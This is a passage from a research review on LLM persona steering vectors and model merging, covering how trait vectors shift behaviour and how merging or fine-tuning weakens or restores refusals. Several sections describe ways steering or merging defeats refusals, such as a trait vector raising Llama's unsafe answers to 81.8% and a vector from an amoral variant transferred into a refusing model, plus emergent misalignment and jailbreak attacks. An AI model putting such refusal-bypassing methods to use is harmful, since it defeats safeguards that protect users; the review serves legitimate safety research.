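| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
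| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The effect of each added unit varies. The first unit of carelessness adds 81 points and the second adds 12, while most of the rise in nervousness comes with the second unit. A developer who wants a moderate level of a trait would have to find the right strength by testing.

The best-known result comes from PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rates the answers from 1 to 5 for each end of the trait, and the benchmark adds the two ratings for a maximum score of 10. On Llama 3 8B, the vectors averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning with LoRA. That is impressive for a method that needs no training, but the best prompting method scored 9.43, and good methods are hard to distinguish when they all score so close to the maximum. The benchmark also tests one vector at a time and doesn't measure side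 effects.

The scores can change sharply with the set-up. Steering never raised Qwen's self-interest score above 20.8 out of 100, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Yet on PersonalityBench, steering Llama towards the self-interested end of agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so it is hard to know whether self-interest is difficult to steer in general or only was in the first test.

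In a further experiment, the model read the situation before each answer and chose how strongly to steer itself on each Big Five trait, from −2 to 2. In one scenario, a food truck owner is invited to join a local association while work piles up. The unsteered model calmly thanks the association and weighs the offer, whereas the steered one starts with "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains that it is swamped. Across 800 scenarios, a judge preferred the steered answers 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, but this is poor evidence that steering leaves other abilities intact, because the model set the strengths close to zero on knowledge questions.

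### Which traits move

Zeng and colleagues drew their 53 traits from four groups: clinicians, primary school teachers, AI agents at work, and a general set that includes the Big Five. They called a trait natural if it started high and hardly rose, and steerable if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points at strength 2.5:

| Group | Traits | Qwen3-8B, steerable | Qwen3-8B, natural | gpt-oss-20b, steerable | gpt-oss-20b, natural |
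|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 17 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| General | 19 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Teachers | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Agents | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The remaining traits were intractable, meaning that either they started low and stayed low or the researchers could not make a vector for them.

Adding trait directions increased exaggerated and undesirable styles the most. In Qwen, the largest average gains were for hyperbole (42 points), impoliteness (41), rigid adherence to protocol (39), hallucination (39) and over-identifying with a patient (37), while trustworthiness gained 0.1 points. A psychologist who had not seen the results sorted the clinical traits into desirable and undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, compared with none of the ten undesirable ones.

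This pattern arises partly because the default virtues had little room to rise. Subtracting their vectors is a better test, which *PERSONA* ran but Zeng and colleagues did not run systematically. In *PERSONA*, subtraction lowered calmness from 96.1 to 54.8, dependability from 93.5 to 68.9 and compassion from 90.8 to 71.8. In that model at least, steering with these vectors can weaken the default virtues more than it can strengthen them.

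In gpt-oss-20b, adding the vector for humour made the answers 27 points less humorous, which a high starting score doesn't explain. Either the vector did not represent humour or adding it disrupted the answers. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same size, which would help to distinguish these two explanations. They also used gpt-oss-20b to score both models' answers, including its own.

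The trait "evil" gave the most useful evidence on whether a vector made from one model works in another. gpt-oss-20b refused to answer when its system prompt called it evil, so there were no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead made the vector from a public variant of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. The original's evil score reached 61.6 at the best setting, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so some answers were very evil and others were barely evil. When the model refused, it often did so partway through its written reasoning, after detecting where the reasoning was heading. A trait vector can evidently work in a closely related model, as task vectors can. The result also implies that a model can contain a direction for a trait it refuses to show.

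### Detecting a trait and causing it

A direction that is useful for detecting a trait may work poorly for steering it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then recorded the model's activations on each character's description and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

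The directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that contradict it, although the regression had used no adjectives. Steering with the directions worked only in a narrow setting. When the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, the extraversion vector moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the vector had no effect at any strength. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, though they only read these and did not score them.

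The method probably explains part of the failure. Regression finds the direction that best predicts the trait, which can differ from the direction in which the trait moves the activations. Suppose a trait raises the first of two activations, and unrelated noise shifts both by the same amount. The best predictor is the first minus the second, because the noise cancels. But adding that direction also lowers the second activation, which has nothing to do with the trait. Frising and Balcells also added their vectors only at the last token of the prompt, whereas persona vectors are usually added at every token of the answer. Maiya and colleagues used a different steering method, and two of their three models kept their personas when prompted to stop role-playing. So prompts don't always override steering, but a developer can't assume that a vector will work regardless of what a user writes.

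### One direction at varying strength

Heyman and Vandeputte asked what a prompt does to the activations, and whether a vector can copy it. They had a model write a sycophantic answer under instruction, then ran the same words through it without the instruction. At each token i, the prompt's effect is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

These differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A standard persona vector adds the same amount everywhere, so it can't match them. Their replacement keeps one direction z for each trait at each layer, and computes the strength from the current activations:

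h → h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training sets the vector w and the number b. If w·h + b is 3 at one word and −1 at the next, the method adds three times z at the first word and nothing at the second.

They compared methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score when each method is just strong enough to bring coherence down to 80 out of 100. "Trained" means that the researchers fitted the direction to reproduce the activations of a prompted model:

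| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona vector, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained, fixed strength, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained, varying strength, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained, fixed strength, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained, varying strength, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength by token clearly helps when the vectors act at a single layer. In the two Llama models, training the direction helps even more, and fixed and varying strength work about equally well when the vectors act at every layer. The wide margin over ordinary persona vectors therefore has several causes.

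These results are consistent with the idea that each trait has one direction. For these three traits, one direction per layer was enough to match or beat prompting at the same level of coherence, although the version that steers all layers uses a separate direction for each of about 30 layers. The results count against the assumption that every word needs the same amount of the trait. This makes sense because an answer can flatter in one phrase and be neutral in the rest. Outside personality, a single direction was not always enough. For some formatting instructions, training barely reduced the mismatch with the prompted activations.

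Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method's activations resembled those of a prompted model. Adding a fixed vector made the activations at that layer less like the prompted model's than they were without steering. Later layers partly corrected this. A vector and a prompt can therefore make a model sound similar while producing quite different activations.

### Whether traits add

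*PERSONA* provides the strongest evidence that the effects of trait vectors add. With the outgoing vector fixed at strength 1, raising the compassionate vector's strength from −1 to 2 increased agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 but extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. Adding the inventive and nervous vectors together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8 on those traits, close to the 88.4 and 45.6 from each vector alone. Their side effects also added. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4.

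*PERSONA* describes its directions as approximately orthogonal, but several are not. The cosine between calm and dependable is 0.75, between nervous and careless 0.60, and between calm and careless −0.71. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues from the same year that also found that personality directions are not independent.

Trait vectors that point in similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. In *PERSONA*, the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60. If the two are about equally long, adding the nervous vector at strength 2 should move the activations 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 vector lengths along the careless direction. Adding the careless vector at strength 1 moves them only one length, yet it raised carelessness to 83.8, while the nervous vector at strength 2 raised it to just 18.2. Unless the lengths differ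 greatly, carelessness must depend on more than how far the activations lie along the careless vector. This is a problem for the linear theory of Ma and colleagues, which assumes that for small pushes this distance determines the score. The result also fits the non-identifiability argument. A cosine, whether high or low, is weak evidence about whether two traits are separate.

The 171 pairs that Zeng and colleagues steered are a much larger test. They cover every pairing of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, and the outcome depended on whether the traits were natural or steerable:

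| Pair | Number | Both traits survive | One wins | Both collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The model shows natural traits without any added vector, so pairs that contain one are an easy test of addition. When neither trait was natural, both survived in only 35 of 120 pairs. Some of the collapsed pairs are surprising, such as anger and evil, which seem to belong together. Similarity between the vectors didn't predict which pairs survived either. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 for pairs that survived and 0.24 for pairs that collapsed, so the failures don't come mainly from opposed directions cancelling out.

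Steering strength may explain why these combinations failed while *PERSONA*'s succeeded. *PERSONA* mostly combined vectors at strength 1, while Zeng and colleagues used 2.5 for both. In the second-order theory, interference grows with the product of the two strengths, so it would be 6.25 times as large at 2.5, while the first-order effects would be only 2.5 times as large. Adding both vectors at that strength could also garble the text, which would lower both scores for reasons unrelated to the traits. The two studies used different models and mostly different pairs, so this explanation is only a guess. Repeating the 171 pairs at lower strengths would test it.

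Averaging the vectors instead of adding them also limits the total push. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, averaged vectors for professional roles, such as an environmentalist and a creative professional, to make a model more original. One task asked for examples of a category, such as square things. GPT-4o-mini rated the originality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 2.57 out of 5 when the prompt only asked for creativity, 3.10 when it listed several roles, 3.46 when several copies of the model held a discussion, and 4.53 with the averaged vector. On a similar task, the model took 19 seconds per question with the averaged vector, compared with 513 for the discussion. Eleven volunteers also preferred the answers produced with the averaged vector, though they rated only three samples per task.

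When the researchers asked the model to redesign the hospital, it proposed community gardens with the environmentalist vector and a "Bioluminous Biome" with the creative one. With the two blended, it proposed "Fractal Forests", gardens inside glass domes. One vector seems to have supplied the content and the other the style, which is close to what composition should look like. The main scores don't test this, because they measure originality and detail, not how strongly each role shows. Every blend that included the creative professional vector scored highly, so that vector may be the main reason for their high scores.

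Adding more roles also stopped helping after three. Pai and colleagues kept the total strength at 2, so each vector had a strength of 1 with two roles and about 0.29 with seven. The later vectors may have added little because each was so weak.

Pai and colleagues also found that the blend moved the activations along both role vectors, which a prompt naming both roles did not do. Arithmetic nearly guarantees the blend's effect at the layer where they add it, because adding (v₁ + v₂)/2 moves the activations along both v₁ and v₂ unless the two vectors are strongly opposed.

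Training vectors in sequence might reduce interference between them. A researcher would train the second vector while the first is active, so that the training can correct for their interaction. That particular combination could then work better, but the second vector would be fitted to a model that already has the first, and might work worse alone or with a different vector. Success would therefore show that a developer can build a good mixture, but not that its traits are separate parts.

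### The same persona by prompt and by steering

Li and colleagues tested whether a persona affects safety in the same way however a model acquires it. They wrote 25 personas based on the Big Five. Ten set a single trait high or low, ten combine several traits, four represent dark personalities such as narcissism, and one is neutral. A model received its persona through a system prompt of about 50 words, through the same prompt plus five harmless sample dialogues, or through steering. For steering, the researchers made a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of contrasting texts and scaled it to length 1. They then added or subtracted one vector for each trait in the persona, across a band of layers. The models faced about 380 harmful requests, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the personas:

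| Model | System prompt | Prompt with dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Steering was the riskiest method for Llama, and the system prompt was the riskiest for the other three. A developer who tested only one method could miss a model's main weakness.

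Prompting Llama to adopt a persona that is both highly conscientious and highly agreeable led to unsafe answers 3.8% of the time, about the same as the 3.3% with no persona. Steering it toward the same persona raised the rate to 81.8%, the highest of any persona, including the one that combines the dark traits. The unsafe answers were coherent and well organised. The researchers had matched how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless prompts, so steering had not simply produced a stronger persona. For a persona with one altered trait, prompting led to more unsafe answers (41.4%) than steering did (29.5%).

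Much of the rise probably has little to do with conscientiousness or agreeableness. The average steered persona already brought Llama to 61.8%, about three quarters of the way from 3.3% to 81.8%. As with the control adapter in *Persona Cartography*, the procedure itself may account for a large share of the effect. Steering with a random vector of the same length would measure that share. The procedure alone doesn't explain the order of the personas as easily. At a quarter of the strength, steering was safer than prompting overall, but the personas that were safest when prompted still tended to be the most dangerous when steered, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The reported p-value of 0.037 implies that this check covered only five personas.

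Li and colleagues partly explain this by geometry. Earlier work found directions in the activations that control whether a model refuses a request. Adding a trait vector v moves the model away from refusing if v points against such a direction r (v·r < 0), whatever the trait means. In Llama, conscientiousness was the trait most opposed to refusal, and neuroticism was the only one aligned with it. *PERSONA* found something similar for neuroticism in Qwen2.5-7B, where the nervous vector cut the success rate of attacks from 25.3% to 21.1%. But the dependable vector left the rate in that model almost unchanged, at 24.9%, so the danger of adding conscientiousness seems to come from Llama's geometry rather than from the trait itself.

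The other models may look safer under steering than they are. Li and colleagues used a strength of 1 for all four models in the main comparison, but Maiya and colleagues needed a strength hundreds of times larger for a small Gemma model than for Llama. The vectors may have differed in length, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a strength that is large for Llama could be tiny for Gemma. This would also explain why the choice of persona made almost no difference in Gemma, where rates ranged only from 9.5% to 11.7%. However, the reversal recurred in one other model, a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step.

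The prompt and the vector give Llama different dispositions, even though a judge who reads its everyday answers sees the same conscientious, agreeable assistant in both cases. A prompt describes a responsible character, and the model can infer from its training that such a character would refuse to help with a crime. The vector moves the activations towards those of conscientious answers to ordinary questions, which need not include any tendency to refuse. The adapters in *Persona Cartography* acted more like the prompt, since raising the same two traits with them made Llama comply less with harmful requests.

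Two methods can therefore produce matching trait scores without changing the same thing. In this case, the vector gave the model the manner of a conscientious assistant but not the values, and a developer who had checked only the prompted version would have approved the vector.

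## Merging a safe model with a capable one

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant for medicine or programming usually wants to preserve its refusals, but they often weaken even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. If safety were a separate part, one team could train a model for ability, another could train one for safety, and a developer could combine the two by arithmetic, much as the chat vector added Meta's assistant training to a Chinese model. The same arithmetic could restore refusals to a model that has lost them, without repeating the safety training.

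Most experiments on this idea measure refusals. Refusals are only one part of a model's values, but they are a more direct test of those values than warmth or extraversion.

### Adding refusals back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried such a repair on Llama 2 7B Chat. They first fine-tuned it separately on five kinds of data: English instructions, Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, code and mathematics. On their own set of 550 harmful questions, the original model gave unsafe answers 2.2% of the time. The fine-tuned versions averaged 33.6% with LoRA and 22.2% with full fine-tuning.

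Their method, RESTA, assumes that this damage is a movement along one direction in the weights:

θ_tuned = θ_safe + τ_task − λδ

Here θ_safe is the original chat model, τ_task is what the developer wanted it to learn, δ is the safety vector and λ is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding γδ leaves

θ_safe + τ_task − (λ − γ)δ

and if γ equals λ, the damage cancels.

Using the chat vector as δ would also add everything the model learned about being helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead deliberately weakened the chat model's safety by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the result from the original chat model to get δ. Adding this δ is the same as subtracting a task vector for harmful compliance, the operation Ilharco and colleagues had used to reduce toxicity. It has the same weakness, because it also subtracts whatever else the model learned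 from those 100 examples.

Bhardwaj and colleagues added the vector at half strength, after using DARE to drop 30% of the fine-tuning changes. Three other sets of harmful questions give a fairer test than the 100 questions, which came from their own set. On these three, they report that unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for the LoRA models and from 9.2% to 1.5% for the fully fine-tuned ones. The vector came from English questions, but it also cut the LoRA models' unsafe answers in Vietnamese from 53.6% to 27.4%, which is still above the original model's 10.2%.

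The repair cost little on the tasks themselves. Scores fell by 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, for a reason that the expansion used earlier for interference makes clear. Fine-tuning stops near a minimum of the task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Adding γδ therefore changes that loss by only about

½γ² δᵀHδ

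with no first-order term. Refusals have no such protection, because fine-tuning did not optimise them, so they can change in proportion to γ. A small enough vector would do little harm to the task the model has just learned, whatever else the vector contained. A better test would cover abilities that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Adding less of the vector

RESTA did much worse on a newer model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to sort questions by topic, using data that included harmful examples. They then compared RESTA with their own method, LSSF, which adds only part of the safety vector. Refusals are the share of requests refused in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

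| Repair | Llama, accuracy | Llama, refusals | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% | 63% | 94% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

In Llama, RESTA destroyed most of the new skill and restored only a third of the refusals. The vector was evidently too large, or contained too much unrelated to safety, for the second-order argument to apply to the task.

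LSSF works as follows:

1. Make a safety vector as in RESTA, here from 500 harmful questions and answers.
2. Run 128 harmful questions, with refusals as the answers, through the safe model, and record the output of each weight matrix.
3. Find the few directions in which those outputs vary most. Call them U.
4. Add only the part of the safety vector that writes to these directions, αUUᵀδ.

The number of directions differs from matrix to matrix, depending on how widely the variation is spread.

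Zhou and colleagues also tested abilities outside the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Its refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the LSSF part of this change to the original model and discarded the rest, refusals again reached 98%, and the other two scores stayed near their original values, at 68.5 and 81.9.

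This is the best evidence so far that a developer can add refusals selectively. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety is isolated from general ability, but they showed only that the remaining part does little harm to several abilities. It may contain more than safety. Their main tests also lack harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so the repaired models could be refusing too much.

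### Restoring refusals through one direction

Another method needs no safety vector at all. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from a direction r in the original model's activations, the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. They write it into the fine-tuned model's weights at one layer:

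W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

where Π keeps only the directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If a matrix used to output h, it now outputs

h + α(r·Πh)r

so the push towards refusal depends on the input, as it does in the variable steering of Heyman and Vandeputte. Suppose that r·Πh is 4 for a harmful request and 0.5 for a harmless one. With α = 0.5, the change adds 2r to the first and 0.25r to the second. The method, SPECTRA, can therefore amplify a refusal signal that still reaches the layer, but it can't create one.

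The results depend heavily on the model. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that other developers had fine-tuned for finance, harmful answers to finance questions fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, fell from 66% to 1%. In a finance version of Llama 2 7B, harmful answers fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and GCG's success rate fell only from 62% to 47%. Two of the other attacks worked as well as before.

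SPECTRA changed false refusals by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. A method that merges selected layers with a safe model raised them by 15 points on average, and adding a fixed refusal vector raised them by 94. The test used 1,000 harmless everyday instructions, most of them far from anything dangerous, so SPECTRA's effect on borderline questions is unclear. The finance version of Gemma also lost 5 points on a yes-or-no reading test.

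Chhabra and colleagues then looked for the source of the damage in a medical version of Llama. At the layer they repaired, fine-tuning had weakened the refusal signal by about a quarter. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. The repair therefore works without reversing the changes that caused most of the loss.

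### When one parent is unsafe

RESTA and LSSF rely on a safe copy of the model and a vector made for the purpose. Developers who merge specialised models from the internet may have neither, and some of those models may be unsafe. A model can become unsafe without its developer intending it, since training on narrow data can cause emergent misalignment.

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues that tested several common merging methods, including plain averaging. The study found that one misaligned model can largely determine how safely the merged model behaves, while task scores hardly change. Roy and colleagues also say the study showed that merging models that are each safe can produce an unsafe one. This second claim is more worrying, but the study's slogan,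 "one bad model spoils the bunch", supports only the first.

Averaging alone would give each of four models a quarter of its change, so a single bad model might seem too diluted to matter. But a quarter of the change need not mean a quarter of the harm, because refusals can collapse well before a vector reaches full strength. Some merging methods also choose the coefficients by testing the merged model on example data. In the simplest form, they minimise

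L_task(θ_w)

where θ_w is the merge with coefficients w. If the unsafe model is the best at the task, this gives it a large share, and nothing in the objective counts against its lack of safety.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to generate examples of safe behaviour and include them, which amounts to minimising

L_task(θ_w) + μL_safety(θ_w)

where μ sets how much safety counts. The method treats safety as one more skill for the merge to keep. It can turn down an unsafe parent, but if that parent's skill and its lack of safety lie in the same task vector, turning it down also loses some of the skill. And by the span argument, it can't supply any change that all the parents lack.

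Roy and colleagues' AlignMerge method starts from an aligned model and limits how far a merge can move it. Its objective has three parts: one draws the merged model towards the specialised models, one penalises movement in directions of the weights that matter for alignment, and one penalises an alignment score below a chosen minimum. The method measures distance by Fisher information, which is large where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output.

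To see how the first two parts interact, take a single direction in which a specialised model lies at distance d from the aligned one. The merge moves a distance x that minimises

G(x − d)² + λFx²

which gives x = dG/(G + λF). G is the Fisher information for the model's output in general, F is the same for alignment, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If G and F are both 9 and λ is 1, the merge moves only halfway towards the specialised model. Where F is zero, it moves the whole way.

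Roy and colleagues report that, across five model families, AlignMerge gave better alignment scores and less toxic text than TIES and two safety-aware methods. It also matched or beat the best specialised model on instruction following and reasoning. One of the alignment scores is the quantity that the third part of the objective protects, so it was expected to improve. The toxicity results and the scores from LLM judges are more informative. The approach also assumes that some directions matter much more for alignment than for everything else, and there is evidence against that assumption.

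### Merging models or mixing their data

A developer can train one model on a mixture of all the data instead of merging separate models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They divided ten sets of preference data into five groups, such as honesty alone or helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained a separate model on each group by DPO and combined the five. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups, chosen in three ways.

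Training for one quality sometimes reduced another. In Mistral, training for honesty lowered harmlessness by 5.2%, and training for harmlessness lowered honesty by 5.1%. Training for helpfulness mostly improved all three qualities in Llama, though it slightly lowered honesty in Mistral.

Yang and colleagues summarise each method by its average percentage gain across the three qualities. The best mixture gained 10.2% in Llama and 1.5% in Mistral. Of 13 merging methods, only four beat it in Llama and only four in Mistral, with just two doing so in both. One of those two is their own method, RESM, which gained 15.0% and 3.4%. Merging therefore isn't better in general, but some kinds of merge are. Both of the methods that won in each model split each task vector into its main directions and reduce the overlap between them, which suggests that interference limited the other methods.

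The average also hides what improved. "Harmlessness" combines a test of safe answers to harmful requests with OR-Bench, a test of whether the model answers harmless questions that merely sound harmful:

| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, mixed | Llama, RESM | Mistral, original | Mistral, mixed | Mistral, RESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.8 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
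| Honesty | 53.5 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Safe answers | 91.2 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Answers harmless questions | 27.0 | 50.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

In Llama, most of RESM's lead comes from refusing fewer harmless questions. It gave slightly fewer safe answers to harmful questions than the original did, and the mixture gave more than either. The rise in the harmlessness average from 59.1 to 79.6 therefore does not show that the merge made Llama much safer. In Mistral, the merge improved both halves of the harmlessness measure, but honesty still fell a little, so merging had not removed the conflict between harmlessness and honesty.

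Yang and colleagues also started from models that already had safety training. They showed that merging can adjust the balance between these qualities, which is easier than adding safety to a model that has none.

### Merging an aligned model back towards its base

Post-training has side effects that developers might want to undo. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.30. Calibration error is the average of such gaps. On one set of very hard science questions, post-training raised the average confidence of Google's Gemma 3 models from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching rise in accuracy.

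They merged each assistant with the base model it came from. A coefficient of 1 gives the assistant and 0 gives the base model. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Coefficient | Knowledge test, accuracy | Knowledge test, calibration error | Instruction following | Toxicity test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
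| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal mixture scored higher on knowledge than either parent and had half the assistant's calibration error. But it was much worse at following instructions, and its toxicity score was almost the same as the base model's.

The mixture at 0.9 kept 98% of what post-training had added to instruction following but lost about two thirds of what it had added to the toxicity score. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same small step lowered the toxicity score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3. Gemma's decline may look more abrupt than it was, because its base model and the three nearest mixtures all scored exactly 43.2, which may mean the test had reached a floor. Even so, the two scores fell at different rates, so post-training had not added a single property called alignment that a developer could reduce evenly.

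Hu and colleagues argue that a merge can't be less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their own figures for Qwen don't fully support this. Every mixture scored slightly below the base model on toxicity, and most scored slightly higher on a test of hazardous knowledge, where higher is worse. The differences are small and may be noise, but merging doesn't guarantee that a mixture's safety lies between that of its parents.

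Scaling the post-training difference beyond full strength also failed. Gemma still followed instructions 75.4% of the time at a coefficient of 1.1, but only 10.3% of the time at 2. The personality vectors for single traits worked at double strength, so the difference from a model's whole post-training seems to tolerate much less scaling than a vector for one trait.

### Whether a safety vector holds only safety

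*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea of merging in safety. Several defences assume that safety training changes the weights in a few special directions. If so, a developer could protect those directions during later training, or remove any harmful change that lies in them. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

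The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its assistant version and found the strongest directions in the difference. They then fine-tuned the assistant on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. If the strongest directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have changed them more than the mathematics training did. Instead, both kinds of training spread their changes about evenly across these directions, as they did across random ones.

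The strongest directions did have more effect on behaviour. When the researchers kept only the part of a change that lay in these directions, more of its effect survived than when they kept a random part of the same size, for both mathematics and harm. They conclude that a model learns easily in these directions, whatever it is learning. On this view, protecting them limits how much later training can change the model, whether the change is good or bad.

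A second experiment used a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, as a careless or malicious user might supply. The table gives the results when the researchers kept half of the directions, either the strongest half or a random half. The first number is accuracy on school mathematics, and the second is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5:

| Model | Before training | Full change | Strongest half | Random half |
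|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

Neither half keeps the mathematics and drops the harm, as a clean separation would require. But the table doesn't fully support the claim that the strongest directions amplify both alike. In all three models, the strongest half added 0.12 more harm than the random half. Its advantage in mathematics was 3 points in the smallest model, 1 in the next and none in the largest. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but in the two larger models the directions that alignment changed look somewhat more relevant to harm than to mathematics.

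Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, not with alignment. If safety had its own region of the weights, harmful training and alignment should overlap there, since one undoes the other. They found much the same in the activations, where harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

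These comparisons would miss a very small safety component. The overlap between two sets of k directions is roughly the number they share divided by k. If alignment and harmful training each had 200 directions and shared only the refusal direction, the overlap would be 0.005. The result for activations has a further problem, because two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two parallel rows of points spread the same way, but a straight line separates them. Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts separate along the refusal direction, though less well after fine-tuning.

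The objection is therefore strong against the idea that the main directions of an alignment update are reserved for safety, but weaker against a narrow repair such as LSSF. LSSF chooses its directions from the model's outputs on harmful questions rather than from the largest changes in the weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test directions chosen that way.

A safety vector can repair a model even if it contains more than safety, as long as it greatly increases refusals and has little other effect on the tasks that matter to the developer. RESTA met this condition for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, although the recipe was nearly the same. That would be expected if a safety vector is a mixture whose side effects depend on the model. The successes show that refusals can be restored with little compute, but each repair needs its own tests because the side effects may differ.

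### Merging in a released model

Developers use merging in models they release. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) describes building Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks, from two copies of an already post-trained Qwen model with 35 billion weights. The team trained one copy on long tasks, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and the other on shorter tasks such as coding and using tools. It then averaged the two copies' weights equally.

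The averaged model beat both parents on tests of workflow automation and command-line work. It scored between them on one office benchmark and slightly below the better parent on another. The Accio Team describes the merge as a way to balance abilities rather than a uniform improvement. The team then trained the merged model further with reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of office tasks.

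The two parents contributed abilities rather than alignment, so Occamy's refusals presumably come from Qwen's original post-training. The recipe describes no separate safety training after the merge. The 12 benchmarks cover office work, tool use, coding and instruction following, but not refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in the experiments with Llama and Gemma, so it could have done the same in either parent. Averaging would then have passed part of that loss on to the merged model, and the final training could have changed the refusals again. To measure these effects, the team would need to test refusals in the original Qwen model, both parents, their average and the released model.

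## How traits nobody trained for spread and survive merging

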